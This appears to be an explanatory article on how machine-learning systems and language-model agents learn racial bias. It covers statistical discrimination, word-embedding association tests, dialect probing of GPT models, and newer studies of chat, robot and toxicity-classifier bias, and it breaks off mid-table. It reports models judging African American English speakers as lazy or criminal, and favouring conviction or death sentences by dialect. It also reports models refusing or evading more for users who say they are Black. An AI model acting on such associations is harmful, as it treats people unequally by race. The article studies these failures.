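# How machine-learning systems learn racial bias from people, and how it persists in deployed agents

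## Race, stereotypes and the ways a system can learn from people

Racial bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a computer system represents or treats people because of their race, or something that signals their race, when the relevant facts about them are the same. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Most of these examples come from people, and include what they wrote, whom they hired and which of two answers they preferred. The examples reflect racial inequality, so a system can learn to treat racial groups differently even though nobody programmed it to. Researchers have found such differences in software that screens applicants, estimates the risk of reoffending and recognises faces. The same concern now extends to agents, which are systems that take actions over several steps towards a goal.

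### Race as a classification

A racial category is a social grouping of people by perceived ancestry or appearance, and its boundaries differ between societies. The US Office of Management and Budget sets the categories for federal statistics in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which describes them as "socio-political constructs" rather than biological or genetic definitions. The directive has seven minimum categories. Its 1977 version had four races and a separate question about Hispanic origin, according to the Congressional Research Service.

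*2022 Census* (Belandi and Gomes, 2023) reports that in Brazil's 2022 census, 45.3% of the population described themselves as brown, a category that the US list lacks. How the census asks about race matters too. Brazil's recorded Asian share fell from 1.1% to 0.4% after interviewers began asking everyone who chose that category to confirm it, and an analyst at the statistics agency thinks the extra question contributed to the drop.

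Benthall and Haynes argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2019) that a race label in a data set records how somebody classified a person under the rules of the time. US census officials, for example, recognised "mulatto" in 1870, added "quadroon" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and abandoned it for good in 1930, when a single Black ancestor was enough for a person to be classified as "Negro". They want every race label to come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

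COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When journalists at ProPublica tested it for racial bias, they took each defendant's race from the records of a Florida sheriff's office. In the long argument about the program that followed, hardly anyone asked how the sheriff's office had determined each defendant's race.

### From category to discrimination

Suppose two people, one Black and one white, apply to be a dispatcher at a delivery company. They have the same experience and the same score on a skills test. A manager who only notes each applicant's race is using racial categories. A stereotype is a belief or learned association that ties a trait to members of a group, for instance that Black applicants tend to be unreliable. Prejudice is hostility or aversion towards the group. Discrimination is unequal treatment, as when the manager calls only the white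 applicant.

Stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination don't always occur together. A manager may know a stereotype and still hire fairly, or may discriminate without feeling any hostility. The second case matters most for software, because a ranking program can encode the association and produce unequal treatment without anything like a feeling.

Economists have two main accounts of why an employer would discriminate. In the first, taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, the employer prefers one group and is willing to pay to act on that preference. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Kenneth Arrow objected that competition should drive such employers out, because rivals without the preference could hire the good workers they turn away. In *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1971), Arrow also modelled employers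 who trade off wages against the proportion of white workers in the firm. The model correctly predicted segregated firms but wrongly predicted equal wages for Black and white workers.

Statistical discrimination needs no such preference. It means judging an individual by a visible group trait because that trait has correlated with what the judge cares about. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, trace the idea to papers that Arrow and Edmund Phelps each published in 1972. In Phelps's model the employer sees an imperfect test score and knows the applicant's group, and combines them:

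estimated ability = *r* × (test score) + (1 − *r*) × (group average)

Here *r*, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. Suppose both applicants score 70 and *r* is 0.5. If the manager believes that white applicants average 60 and Black applicants 50, the estimates are 65 and 60, and the white applicant gets the job. The estimates can differ even when the manager believes the averages are equal. If both groups average 55 but the test is less reliable for Black applicants (*r* of 0.25 instead of 0.5), good Black applicants lose out because their scores count for less, and a score of 75 yields an estimate of 65 for a white applicant but 60 for a Black one.

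Machine learning works much like Phelps's manager. Training rewards any feature that improves prediction, whatever the reason for the correlation. It can also reproduce other people's taste-based discrimination. If earlier managers at the delivery company rejected Black applicants because they disliked them, a program trained to predict those managers' decisions will learn to reject Black applicants too, and the records won't show the motive.

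### Why deleting the race field does not remove race

If a company deletes race from its application form, applications still include a name and a postcode, perhaps a photograph, and a cover letter whose dialect may suggest the writer's background. Each of these can be a proxy, a feature that carries information about race when race is not stated. Researchers call bias overt when naming race triggers it, and covert when only a proxy signals race.

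Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, explains why filtering out race fails. Training searches for whatever best predicts the target, so when race, a proxy and the target all correlate, blocking race makes the proxy the next best predictor and the results hardly change. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Facebook never asked its American users for their race, but it offered advertisers an "ethnic affinity" category inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with. ProPublica showed that advertisers could use it to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian users from housing advertisements. Facebook withdrew the feature, but Benthall and Haynes cite later research that found other ways to discriminate on the platform.

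Philosophers disagree about what makes a feature a proxy in the morally relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the American ZIP code as a test case. On one account, a feature is a proxy for race only if it predicts the outcome solely through its correlation with race. ZIP code is not a proxy on this account, because it also predicts loan repayment through wealth. On another account, ZIP code is a proxy because past housing discrimination explains its correlation with race. The broader definition is safer for finding out whether race affects a system's output, because it misses fewer cases and leaves the moral question open.

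### How people teach a language model

A language model is a system trained to continue text. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of writing and train a neural network to predict the next fragment of a word. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers slightly to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. To predict well, the network must learn grammar and facts. Its predictions also improve when it learns which descriptions writers tend to attach to which people.

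Developers then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers written by paid workers. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and they adjust the language model towards answers that score well.

The resulting model still only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that carries out its requests, such as searching the web or sending an email, and feeds the results back so that it can take the next step. Many agents also have long-term memory, which stores past interactions so that the software can retrieve text from them to guide later answers. At the delivery company, an agent might read the applications, rank them, write to the applicants and retrieve its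 records from the last round of hiring.

People's habits can reach such a system by several routes:

- Recorded language. Articles, forum posts and transcripts enter through pretraining, though their writers had no thought of teaching a machine.
- Recorded decisions. The company's old hiring files show whom managers chose. A British case from 1988 involved a hand-written program: St George's Hospital Medical School screened applicants with software that copied the way its staff made their choices. An inquiry found that it unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names, as Johnson recounts.
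- Demonstrations and ratings. Workers write model answers or choose between answers, and their preferences shape what the system produces.
- Live use. Messages, clicks and corrections change a system after release, if its makers let them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted 16 hours.
- Action among others. The system deals with people or with other systems, and what it gains or loses alters its later choices.
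- Other models. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, so that human habits arrive second-hand.

### When a learned regularity counts as bias

Johnson uses a toy program to show that a very simple algorithm can produce a stereotype. The program's data consists of people's ages, each labelled "good" or "bad" with computers. To classify a newcomer, it finds the five people closest in age and takes the majority label. If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", an older newcomer gets that label too. The generalisation that old people are bad with computers exists only in the distribution of the examples, not in any line of code.

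Johnson gives three possible explanations for this pattern in the data. The sample may be unrepresentative, perhaps because it was drawn at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted-living home. The person labelling the data may have unfairly marked older people down. Or the sample and labels may be correct, because the pattern really exists in a society that has treated older people badly. Everyone can agree that the first two are faults, but people disagree about the third.

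One camp judges fairness by whether predictions are accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that a fair score must mean the same thing for every group, so about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of success should succeed, whatever their race. Benjamin Eva asks that each group's average score match its actual rate of success. These conditions are appealing because a score that met neither would mislead the people who rely on it.

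A hypothetical example shows what this standard permits. Suppose 300 white and 300 Black people apply to the delivery company, and 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants would do well in the job as the company measures it. A program rates each applicant "high" or "low". In both groups, 80% of those rated high and 20% of those rated low would do well, so a rating means the same thing for everyone. These figures require the program to rate 200 white applicants high but only 100 Black applicants. Among the people who would have done well, it rates 20 of 180 white applicants low, about 11%, and 40 of 120 Black applicants, about 33%, which is three times the rate. The argument over COMPAS was about the same kind of conflict, and computer scientists have since proved that no imperfect predictor can equalise both the meaning of its scores and its error rates when the groups'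 underlying rates differ.

The other camp asks where the 60% and the 40% came from. The figures may partly reflect bad measurement. "Does well" might mean "gets good reviews from supervisors", and supervisors may mark Black staff down. Similarly, arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Defenders of accuracy can accept this objection, since it is about inaccuracy. The case is harder if the measurement is sound and Black dispatchers miss more shifts because fewer of them own a car, owing to a wealth gap rooted in a long history of discrimination. Deborah Hellman argues that a company acting on this difference carries the old injustice into a new domain, and so has a moral reason not to act on it, though other reasons can outweigh that one.

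Johnson goes further and doubts that accuracy can be a neutral standard. A philosophy department that hires on publication record will disadvantage women, who make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but wrote only 14 to 16% of the published papers. If the department ignores publications, it gets worse at picking people who succeed by the usual academic standards, which were set by an unequal profession. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution. Kasy (2024) makes a related criticism from economics in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, arguing that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from profit maximisation and so build in the interests of whoever makes the decision.

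The critics have the stronger argument, at least on whether accuracy is enough. If accuracy were the only test, Phelps's manager would be unbiased as long as the group averages were right, even though the manager prefers one of two applicants with identical scores because of race. The law forbids this in most contexts. Accuracy is still worth checking, because a system that is wrong about one group more than another fails on either view. But the phrase "relevant facts" in the definition of racial bias depends on an unstated judgement about which facts may count. People have to argue about that judgement, such as whether it is fair to ask that a dispatcher own a car, because it can't be settled by measurement.

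Benthall and Haynes think designers face a dilemma whichever way that argument goes. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses racial labels, even to correct the inequality, helps to entrench categories that were unequal from the start. They propose using software to find the segregated groups. It would add up the personal features of each neighbourhood's residents, find the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods, and sort people by that combination. Designers could then equalise treatment across the resulting groups. They had not built or tested this, and they concede that the groups might not resemble races at all. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) calls it a grave error to replace existing racial categories with inferred ones. The objection has force because people discriminate by the categories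 they know, and an audit that drops those categories could miss the discrimination.

### Copied bias and bias of the learner's own

In most of the routes above, the system copies people who associated a group with a trait or favoured one group over another. A system can also learn a bias that nobody held. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical bank whose loan records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A program trained on those records might mark down the next Jamila, although no loan officer thought the name mattered. It also describes a real case, in which face-analysis software trained on photographs of celebrities learned to treat make-up as a sign that a face was female, and so did worse on ordinary women.

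A system can also become biased without any human examples. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained simulated players to pick partners for a task, and the players came to choose by colour because it happened to correlate with how well a partner cooperated. The players did not learn from text, so removing prejudice from training text would not have helped. The bias came from the make-up of the population and from colour being easier to see than each partner's conduct was to track.

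## Associations learned from recorded talk and writing

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for one another, such as news reports, wedding announcements, forum arguments and jokes about how somebody talks. A model can pick up a racial stereotype from this writing even if no sentence states it. Such models treat words as similar when they appear in similar contexts, and writers use different names and dialects in different contexts.

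### How prediction brings names and traits together

Word embeddings, which came before today's language models, are the simplest example of the mechanism. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically about 300, that represents one word. GloVe, a widely used program for building embeddings, counts which words occur near each other across a huge body of text, then adjusts the lists until words with similar neighbours have similar lists.

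Two numbers per word are enough to show the effect. Imagine a small collection of text in which a program counts how often each word occurs near "party" and near "police". "Lovely" occurs 40 times near "party" and 10 times near "police", and "nasty" has the opposite pattern, 10 and 40. The counts for four names are in between:

| Name | Near "party" | Near "police" | Similarity to "lovely" | Similarity to "nasty" | Difference |
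|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 30 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Greg | 20 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Lakisha | 20 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| Jamal | 10 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.98 | −0.33 |

If each word's pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, the similarity between two words here is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Jamal" ends up much closer to "nasty" than to "lovely", although "Jamal" and "nasty" may never occur in the same sentence. It is enough that both tend to occur near "police". A model could therefore learn the association from a newspaper that named Black suspects more often than white ones, even if the newspaper never printed a hostile adjective.

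A language model also turns words into lists of numbers, but it recomputes them for every passage to reflect the surrounding text. This lets it associate traits with ways of writing as well as with names. A post that opens with "he finna" ("he is about to") will probably continue in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed varieties of English that many Black Americans speak, so a model that detects the dialect predicts the next words better. Any later prediction can then depend on the dialect, including which adjectives the model predicts will describe the writer.

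### The word-embedding association test

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that embeddings contain many of the associations that psychologists find in people. They started from the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into pairs of categories. People are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words than at pairing insects with pleasant words, and psychologists take the extra speed as evidence of a mental link. In a 1998 experiment, 26 participants also paired pleasant words more easily with typically white names than with typically Black ones.

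Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their test takes two sets of names, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). Each name *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = (average cosine between *w* and the words in A) − (average cosine between *w* and the words in B)

The size of the bias is the gap between the two sets of names, measured in standard deviations:

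*d* = (average *s* over X − average *s* over Y) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the names)

In the invented example, A contains only "lovely" and B only "nasty", so the last column of the table is *s*. The white names average 0.23 and the Black names −0.26, a gap of 0.49. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.30, so *d* is about 1.65, out of a maximum of 2. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the test redivides the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger. Four names allow only six such divisions, too few to rule out chance in this example.

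The test used an existing GloVe embedding built from 840 billion words of web text, with 32 white names, 32 Black names, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words. White names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.41, and fewer than one in 100 million random divisions of the names gave a larger gap. The researchers also tested names from a hiring experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, changing only the names. Applicants with white names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those white names were also closer to pleasant words, with a *d* of 1.50 on one list of words and 1.28 on another.

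This result shows that ordinary writing contains an association in the same direction as the employers' discrimination. It doesn't show that the employers learned their bias from text, or that software using the embedding would turn down the same people. The numbers also can't be used to judge whether the embedding is more biased than people are, because the human test compares people, while this one compares words and so measures something like an average over everyone who wrote the text. The researchers had to drop some Black names because they appeared too rarely on the web for their lists of numbers to be reliable.

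*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), describes how a simple program might rate film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. With this embedding, the program would give a review a lower rating if the actor in it had a Black name. The draft also reports that, across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female words in the embedding correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in that occupation. The embedding learns facts and stereotypes from the same word counts, so the prejudice is not stored separately and can't be deleted on its own.

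The word "necessarily" is missing from the published title. This weaker title fits the evidence better because the researchers tested existing embeddings and did not try to build one without the bias.

### Judging a speaker by dialect

The embedding test needs a name, which most writing doesn't include, but dialect is harder to leave out. Linguists have studied reactions to dialect since the 1960s with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. American listeners can often tell that a speaker of African American English (AAE) is Black. In one such experiment, people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE than when the same person used standard American English.

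Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models and called it matched-guise probing. They gave a model an unfinished sentence such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and filled the gap with a tweet. One version was in AAE ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and the other in standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"). They never mentioned race. For each adjective that could come next, they then compared the probabilities that the model gave it:

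association with AAE = average over all pairs of log [ P(adjective after the AAE version) / P(adjective after the standard version) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the AAE tweet and 0.2% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and the score, its natural logarithm, is 0.69. A score of zero would mean the dialect made no difference.

They used 2,019 AAE tweets paired with standard English translations. They also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because an employer comparing two applicants' posts would rarely find them saying the same thing. Both tests gave similar results. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

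The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans picked from a list the five traits that best described various ethnic groups. In 1933 the top five for Black Americans were lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid. By 2012, in a later study of the same kind, they were loud, loyal, musical, religious and aggressive. The preprint, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the models' top five, both when a prompt named Black people and when it contained only AAE:

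| Model | Race named | Only AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every trait in the overt column is positive and every trait in the covert column is negative. The covert lists resemble the human answers of 1933 most and those of 2012 least. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the human and model lists were made differently. The Princeton participants chose the traits they thought most typical of a group.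 The models' lists contain the adjectives whose probability rises most from one dialect to the other, even if that probability is still tiny. The contrast between the overt and covert columns does not have this problem, because both come from the same calculation.

The researchers tested eight features of AAE one at a time, such as "be" for habitual actions, "ain't", and leaving out "is" or "are". Each strengthened the stereotypes, though by very different amounts, and text with more of the features produced stronger stereotypes. To check whether the models react badly to any informal or incorrect-looking text, the researchers also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text full of random errors, and found that neither dialect in general nor errors accounted for the result.

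#### Jobs and sentences

The same method works with occupations in place of adjectives. The models linked AAE least to jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, along with singer, musician and comedian. Jobs more strongly linked to AAE tended to have lower prestige in a national survey, but the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

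For the criminal cases, the researchers described a trial in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, again one of the tweets. They counted whichever verdict had the higher probability, after correcting for each verdict word's probability without a tweet.

| Decision | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death rather than life for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

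In relative terms, that is 11% more convictions and 21% more death sentences. The effect on convictions appeared in every model tested, though T5 could not be tested because its vocabulary lacked the necessary words. The effect on death sentences appeared in every model except T5, and that exception was due to the smaller "base" version.

These percentages can't be used to predict the outcomes of real trials. A model that convicts more than 60% of the time in either dialect, based on a tweet about a bad dream, is not imitating a judge, because no court would convict anyone on that evidence. The researchers deliberately left out other evidence so that only the dialect could explain a difference. The experiment therefore establishes the direction of the bias, but not how much of it would remain if a model also had a case file to read.

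#### What human feedback changed

Developers had hoped that larger models and training on human feedback would reduce racial bias, and both did when race was named. Larger models also processed African American English better, but they showed more covert prejudice than smaller ones.

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, from −2 to 2. When the prompt named Black people, the score rose from −0.22 to 1.05. GPT-3's adjectives for these prompts included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all compliments. (The journal article omits the minus sign from −0.22, but the preprint includes it, and the reported statistical test only works out if the number is negative.) When the prompt contained only African American English (AAE),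 the score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gap between overt and covert bias grew because overt bias decreased while covert bias stayed roughly the same. The measurements therefore don't support the claim, often made about this result, that human feedback made covert racism worse. However, the comparison used only one pair of models and nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

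The researchers think this happens because developers remove only the racism they know how to recognise. Human feedback data contained plenty of examples that discouraged insults, but common datasets had none that taught a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English alike. Reward models also tend to score AAE lower. This explanation fits the results well and can be tested. If it is right, feedback that includes paired examples in both dialects should narrow the covert gap.

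### How filters remove AAE from training text

Part of the problem arises before training starts. Developers download far more of the web than they want to use, then filter it automatically. A quality filter typically scores each page by how closely it resembles writing the developers regard as good, and a toxicity filter scores it by how offensive it seems. Developers leave pages with bad scores out of the training data.

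Quality and toxicity filters can both mistake dialect for a defect. If a quality filter's "good" examples are mostly edited prose, a sentence that leaves out "is" looks like poor writing, although the omission follows a rule of AAE grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which grammar and word choice typical of AAE changed whether software classified a post as hate speech. It also describes a 2025 study in which Nicholas Deas and colleagues found that both kinds of filter removed AAE disproportionately often. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in the major training sets they examined.

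Filtering may also change what kind of AAE remains in the training data. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains "mock Ebonics", in which outsiders parody Black speech. If filters remove much of what AAE speakers write for each other but miss the parodies, parody and quotation could make up more of the AAE that a model learns from. This would help explain why models associate the dialect with such old stereotypes, but it is a guess.

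The shortage of AAE plausibly makes models less accurate. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in several non-standard varieties of English, and accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three grammatical features explained most of the loss in several dialects: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". *The Dialect Tax* (2026) traces such gaps to every stage of building and running a model, starting with the step that splits words into fragments, so filtering can't be the only cause.

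More AAE in the training data would probably help models understand it. It is less clear whether it would weaken the stereotypes, because the larger models in Hofmann and colleagues' study processed AAE better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

### What newer models do

The newest model that Hofmann and colleagues tested was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Later studies of newer models and more ordinary uses have had more mixed results.

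#### Answers that change with the user's writing

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) studied what happens when a person chats with a model and then asks it for advice. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various language models from a dataset that records each person's ethnicity, age and gender. They added either a yes-or-no question or a request for a suggested salary to the end of each conversation. The questions were the same for everyone, and the right answers did not depend on who was asking. A doctor checked this for the medical questions. They tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

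Both models often gave Black and white users different answers. For Llama 3, the probability of a "yes" differed significantly on a little under half of the medical questions, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The direction of the difference varied with the subject:

- **Salary.** Both models suggested lower starting salaries for non-white users with the same qualifications. The largest average difference was just over $400.
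- **Medical advice.** Both tended to advise non-white users to see a doctor more often than white users with the same symptoms. Users of mixed ethnicity were the exception and got this advice less often.
- **Legal information.** Llama 3 showed no overall ethnic bias. Qwen3 gave Black users answers that favoured their side more often than it did for white users, and gave users of mixed ethnicity such answers less often.
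- **Politically charged facts.** Both gave Black users more answers of the kind that American conservatives favour, and Hispanic users more of the kind that liberals favour. An example is whether climate change is making extreme weather more common.

These differences do not all amount to worse treatment. More advice to see a doctor could protect some patients and waste the time of others. The salary gap is plainly a disadvantage, but a small one. The political answers are arguably the most troubling, because people received different answers to factual questions.

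The study is more realistic than matched-guise probing, but it is harder to tell what the models were reacting to. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, and many were about the person's values or something controversial. Some users may have stated their ethnicity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about AAE in particular and may partly reflect nationality. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small nudge has the most effect. The share of affected questions would probably be lower in a random selection.

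Not every study of dialect finds a difference. Kearney and colleagues cite work by Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues that found no significant difference between AAE and standard English in recommendations of places to live and universities to attend.

#### Saying you are Black and sounding Black

Haq and Saldías tried to separate the effect of stating an identity from the effect of signalling it through dialect. They asked two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some runs the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others he gave no introduction and wrote the request in standard English, African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Singaporean comparison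 concerns nationality rather than race.

Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When users signalled their identity only through dialect, refusals nearly disappeared, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". They believe safety training reacts to explicit words such as "Black" but not to dialect.

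Their own counts suggest a simpler reading. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were outright ones. The other 1,705 were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which look more like confusion over half a sentence than like caution. They were distributed as follows:

| Request | Replies that evaded the task | Share of 2,219 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction as a Black man | 630 | 28% |
| Introductions as a white or Singaporean man (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
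| No introduction, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No introduction, standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No introduction, Singlish | 16 | 1% |

When neither user introduced himself, one who wrote in AAE did slightly worse than one who wrote in standard English. Whether the user introduced himself mattered most, and beyond that, whether he called himself Black. The second effect is overt racial bias. It could matter for assistants that store facts about their users, since a saved note of someone's race might have the same effect as the introduction in every later conversation.

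The dialects also affected tone. When asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models tended to refer vaguely to legal trouble if users had introduced themselves as Black or Singaporean, but told users writing in AAE or Singlish about his conviction and time in prison. Averaged over all the prompts, these differences were very small. The researchers also represented each dialect with a single sentence, composed with the help of a language model, which is weak evidence of how the models treat real speakers.

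These results differ in direction from what Hofmann and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which produced only positive descriptions when a prompt named Black people. The two findings are compatible, because a model can describe a group positively and still give worse service to someone who says they belong to it.

#### Race or prestige?

AAE signals race, but many Americans also regard it as a low-prestige way of speaking. An experiment that compares it only with standard American English can't separate the two effects. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed a study to do so, which won a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. Abdullah explains in an interview by Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that they added two varieties from Nigeria: Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Speakers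 of both are mostly Black, but the standard variety is the language of schools and government and has much higher prestige. If race drives the judgements, speakers of both should be judged unfavourably, whereas if prestige does, speakers of Nigerian Standard English should be judged more favourably than speakers of Pidgin.

The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They chose housing because American landlords have a documented history of offering fewer viewings to telephone callers who sound Black. The three roles let them check whether bias grows as the relationship becomes closer. According to Dalhousie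 News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the experiment produced more than half a million scores and showed that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Covert dialect bias therefore persists in later models than those in which Hofmann and colleagues found it.

One weakness of this design is that Nigerian English signals nationality as well as race. A model that marks down its speakers might be drawing on stereotypes about Nigerians rather than about Black people. The same doubt applies to spoken English. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian ones, although all of them read the same script. This is evidence of bias by accent and perhaps nationality, but only indirect evidence of bias by race.

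Abdullah argues that ordinary tests miss covert bias because it lies in the probabilities of words rather than in the model's final text. This is a fair warning about testing, but how much the probabilities matter depends on how the model is used. A small shift may never change a reply in a chat, but it can change who is at the top when a company uses the model's scores to rank 500 applicants for a flat.

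### Robots that act on learned associations

When a model controls a machine, the model's associations can affect how the machine moves. Andrew Hundt and colleagues demonstrated this in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), using a simulated robot arm that relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP learns from captioned pictures on the web and represents both pictures and words as lists of numbers, placing a picture near the words that tend to describe it. The mechanism is the same as for "Jamal" and "nasty", except that one of the items is a photograph.

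The robot's job was to put blocks in a box. Each block had a photograph of a person's face, and the people varied in race and gender. The researchers gave 62 commands, including "pack the doctor in the brown box" and "pack the criminal in the brown box". A photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so a robot without bias would do nothing or choose at random.

The robot picked Black men as the "criminal" about 10% more often than white men, and Latino men as the "janitor" about 10% more often than white men. It picked women of every ethnicity as the "doctor" less often than men. Across all the commands, it chose men 8% more often than women, and it chose Black women least often. These findings concern race and gender directly, since the faces came with racial labels. Hundt has argued that a well-designed robot would refuse the command about the criminal. That seems right.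 Besides its biased associations, the software had the fault of always looking for the best match, even when no match could be justified.

Robots have since begun to use language models to plan their actions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues, including Hundt, described people to several language models and asked how a robot should behave towards them. The tasks included choosing a facial expression, how close to stand and whom to rescue, judging whether somebody was a security risk, and assigning work. The models' answers discriminated by several characteristics. For example, the models labelled "gypsy" people untrustworthy, but not "European" people.

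That example concerns ethnicity, because "gypsy" is a name, often an insulting one, for the Roma. The bias is also overt, since the prompt named the group. The study tested the instructions a model would give a robot rather than the robot's movements, so it doesn't show how many of those instructions a finished machine would carry out.

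## Bias learned from human ratings

Developers also pay people to judge text. Raters say whether a post is offensive, or which of two answers is better, and a program learns to predict their judgements. A rater who sees one line of text, with nothing about its author, has little to judge by except the wording. If the rater finds a dialect rude, that reaction becomes part of the label.

### Toxicity labels

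Websites use toxicity classifiers, which estimate how offensive a comment is, to help decide which comments to hide. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train these classifiers. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, had labeled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 others as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The collections don't record the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model that had learned which words are typical of African American English (AAE) from 60 million tweets matched to census data.

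The more a tweet's words resembled AAE, the more likely raters were to label it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). Leaving out any single word barely changed either correlation. The correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was close to zero, so raters seem to have read AAE as rude rather than hateful.

These correlations don't prove that the raters were unfair. The people who built the first collection began by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and that search may have brought in AAE tweets that were more offensive than average. What happened next is harder to excuse. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and compared its verdicts on new tweets with the raters' labels:

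| Training labels | Dialect | Wrongly flagged as offensive or abusive | Wrongly passed as harmless | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
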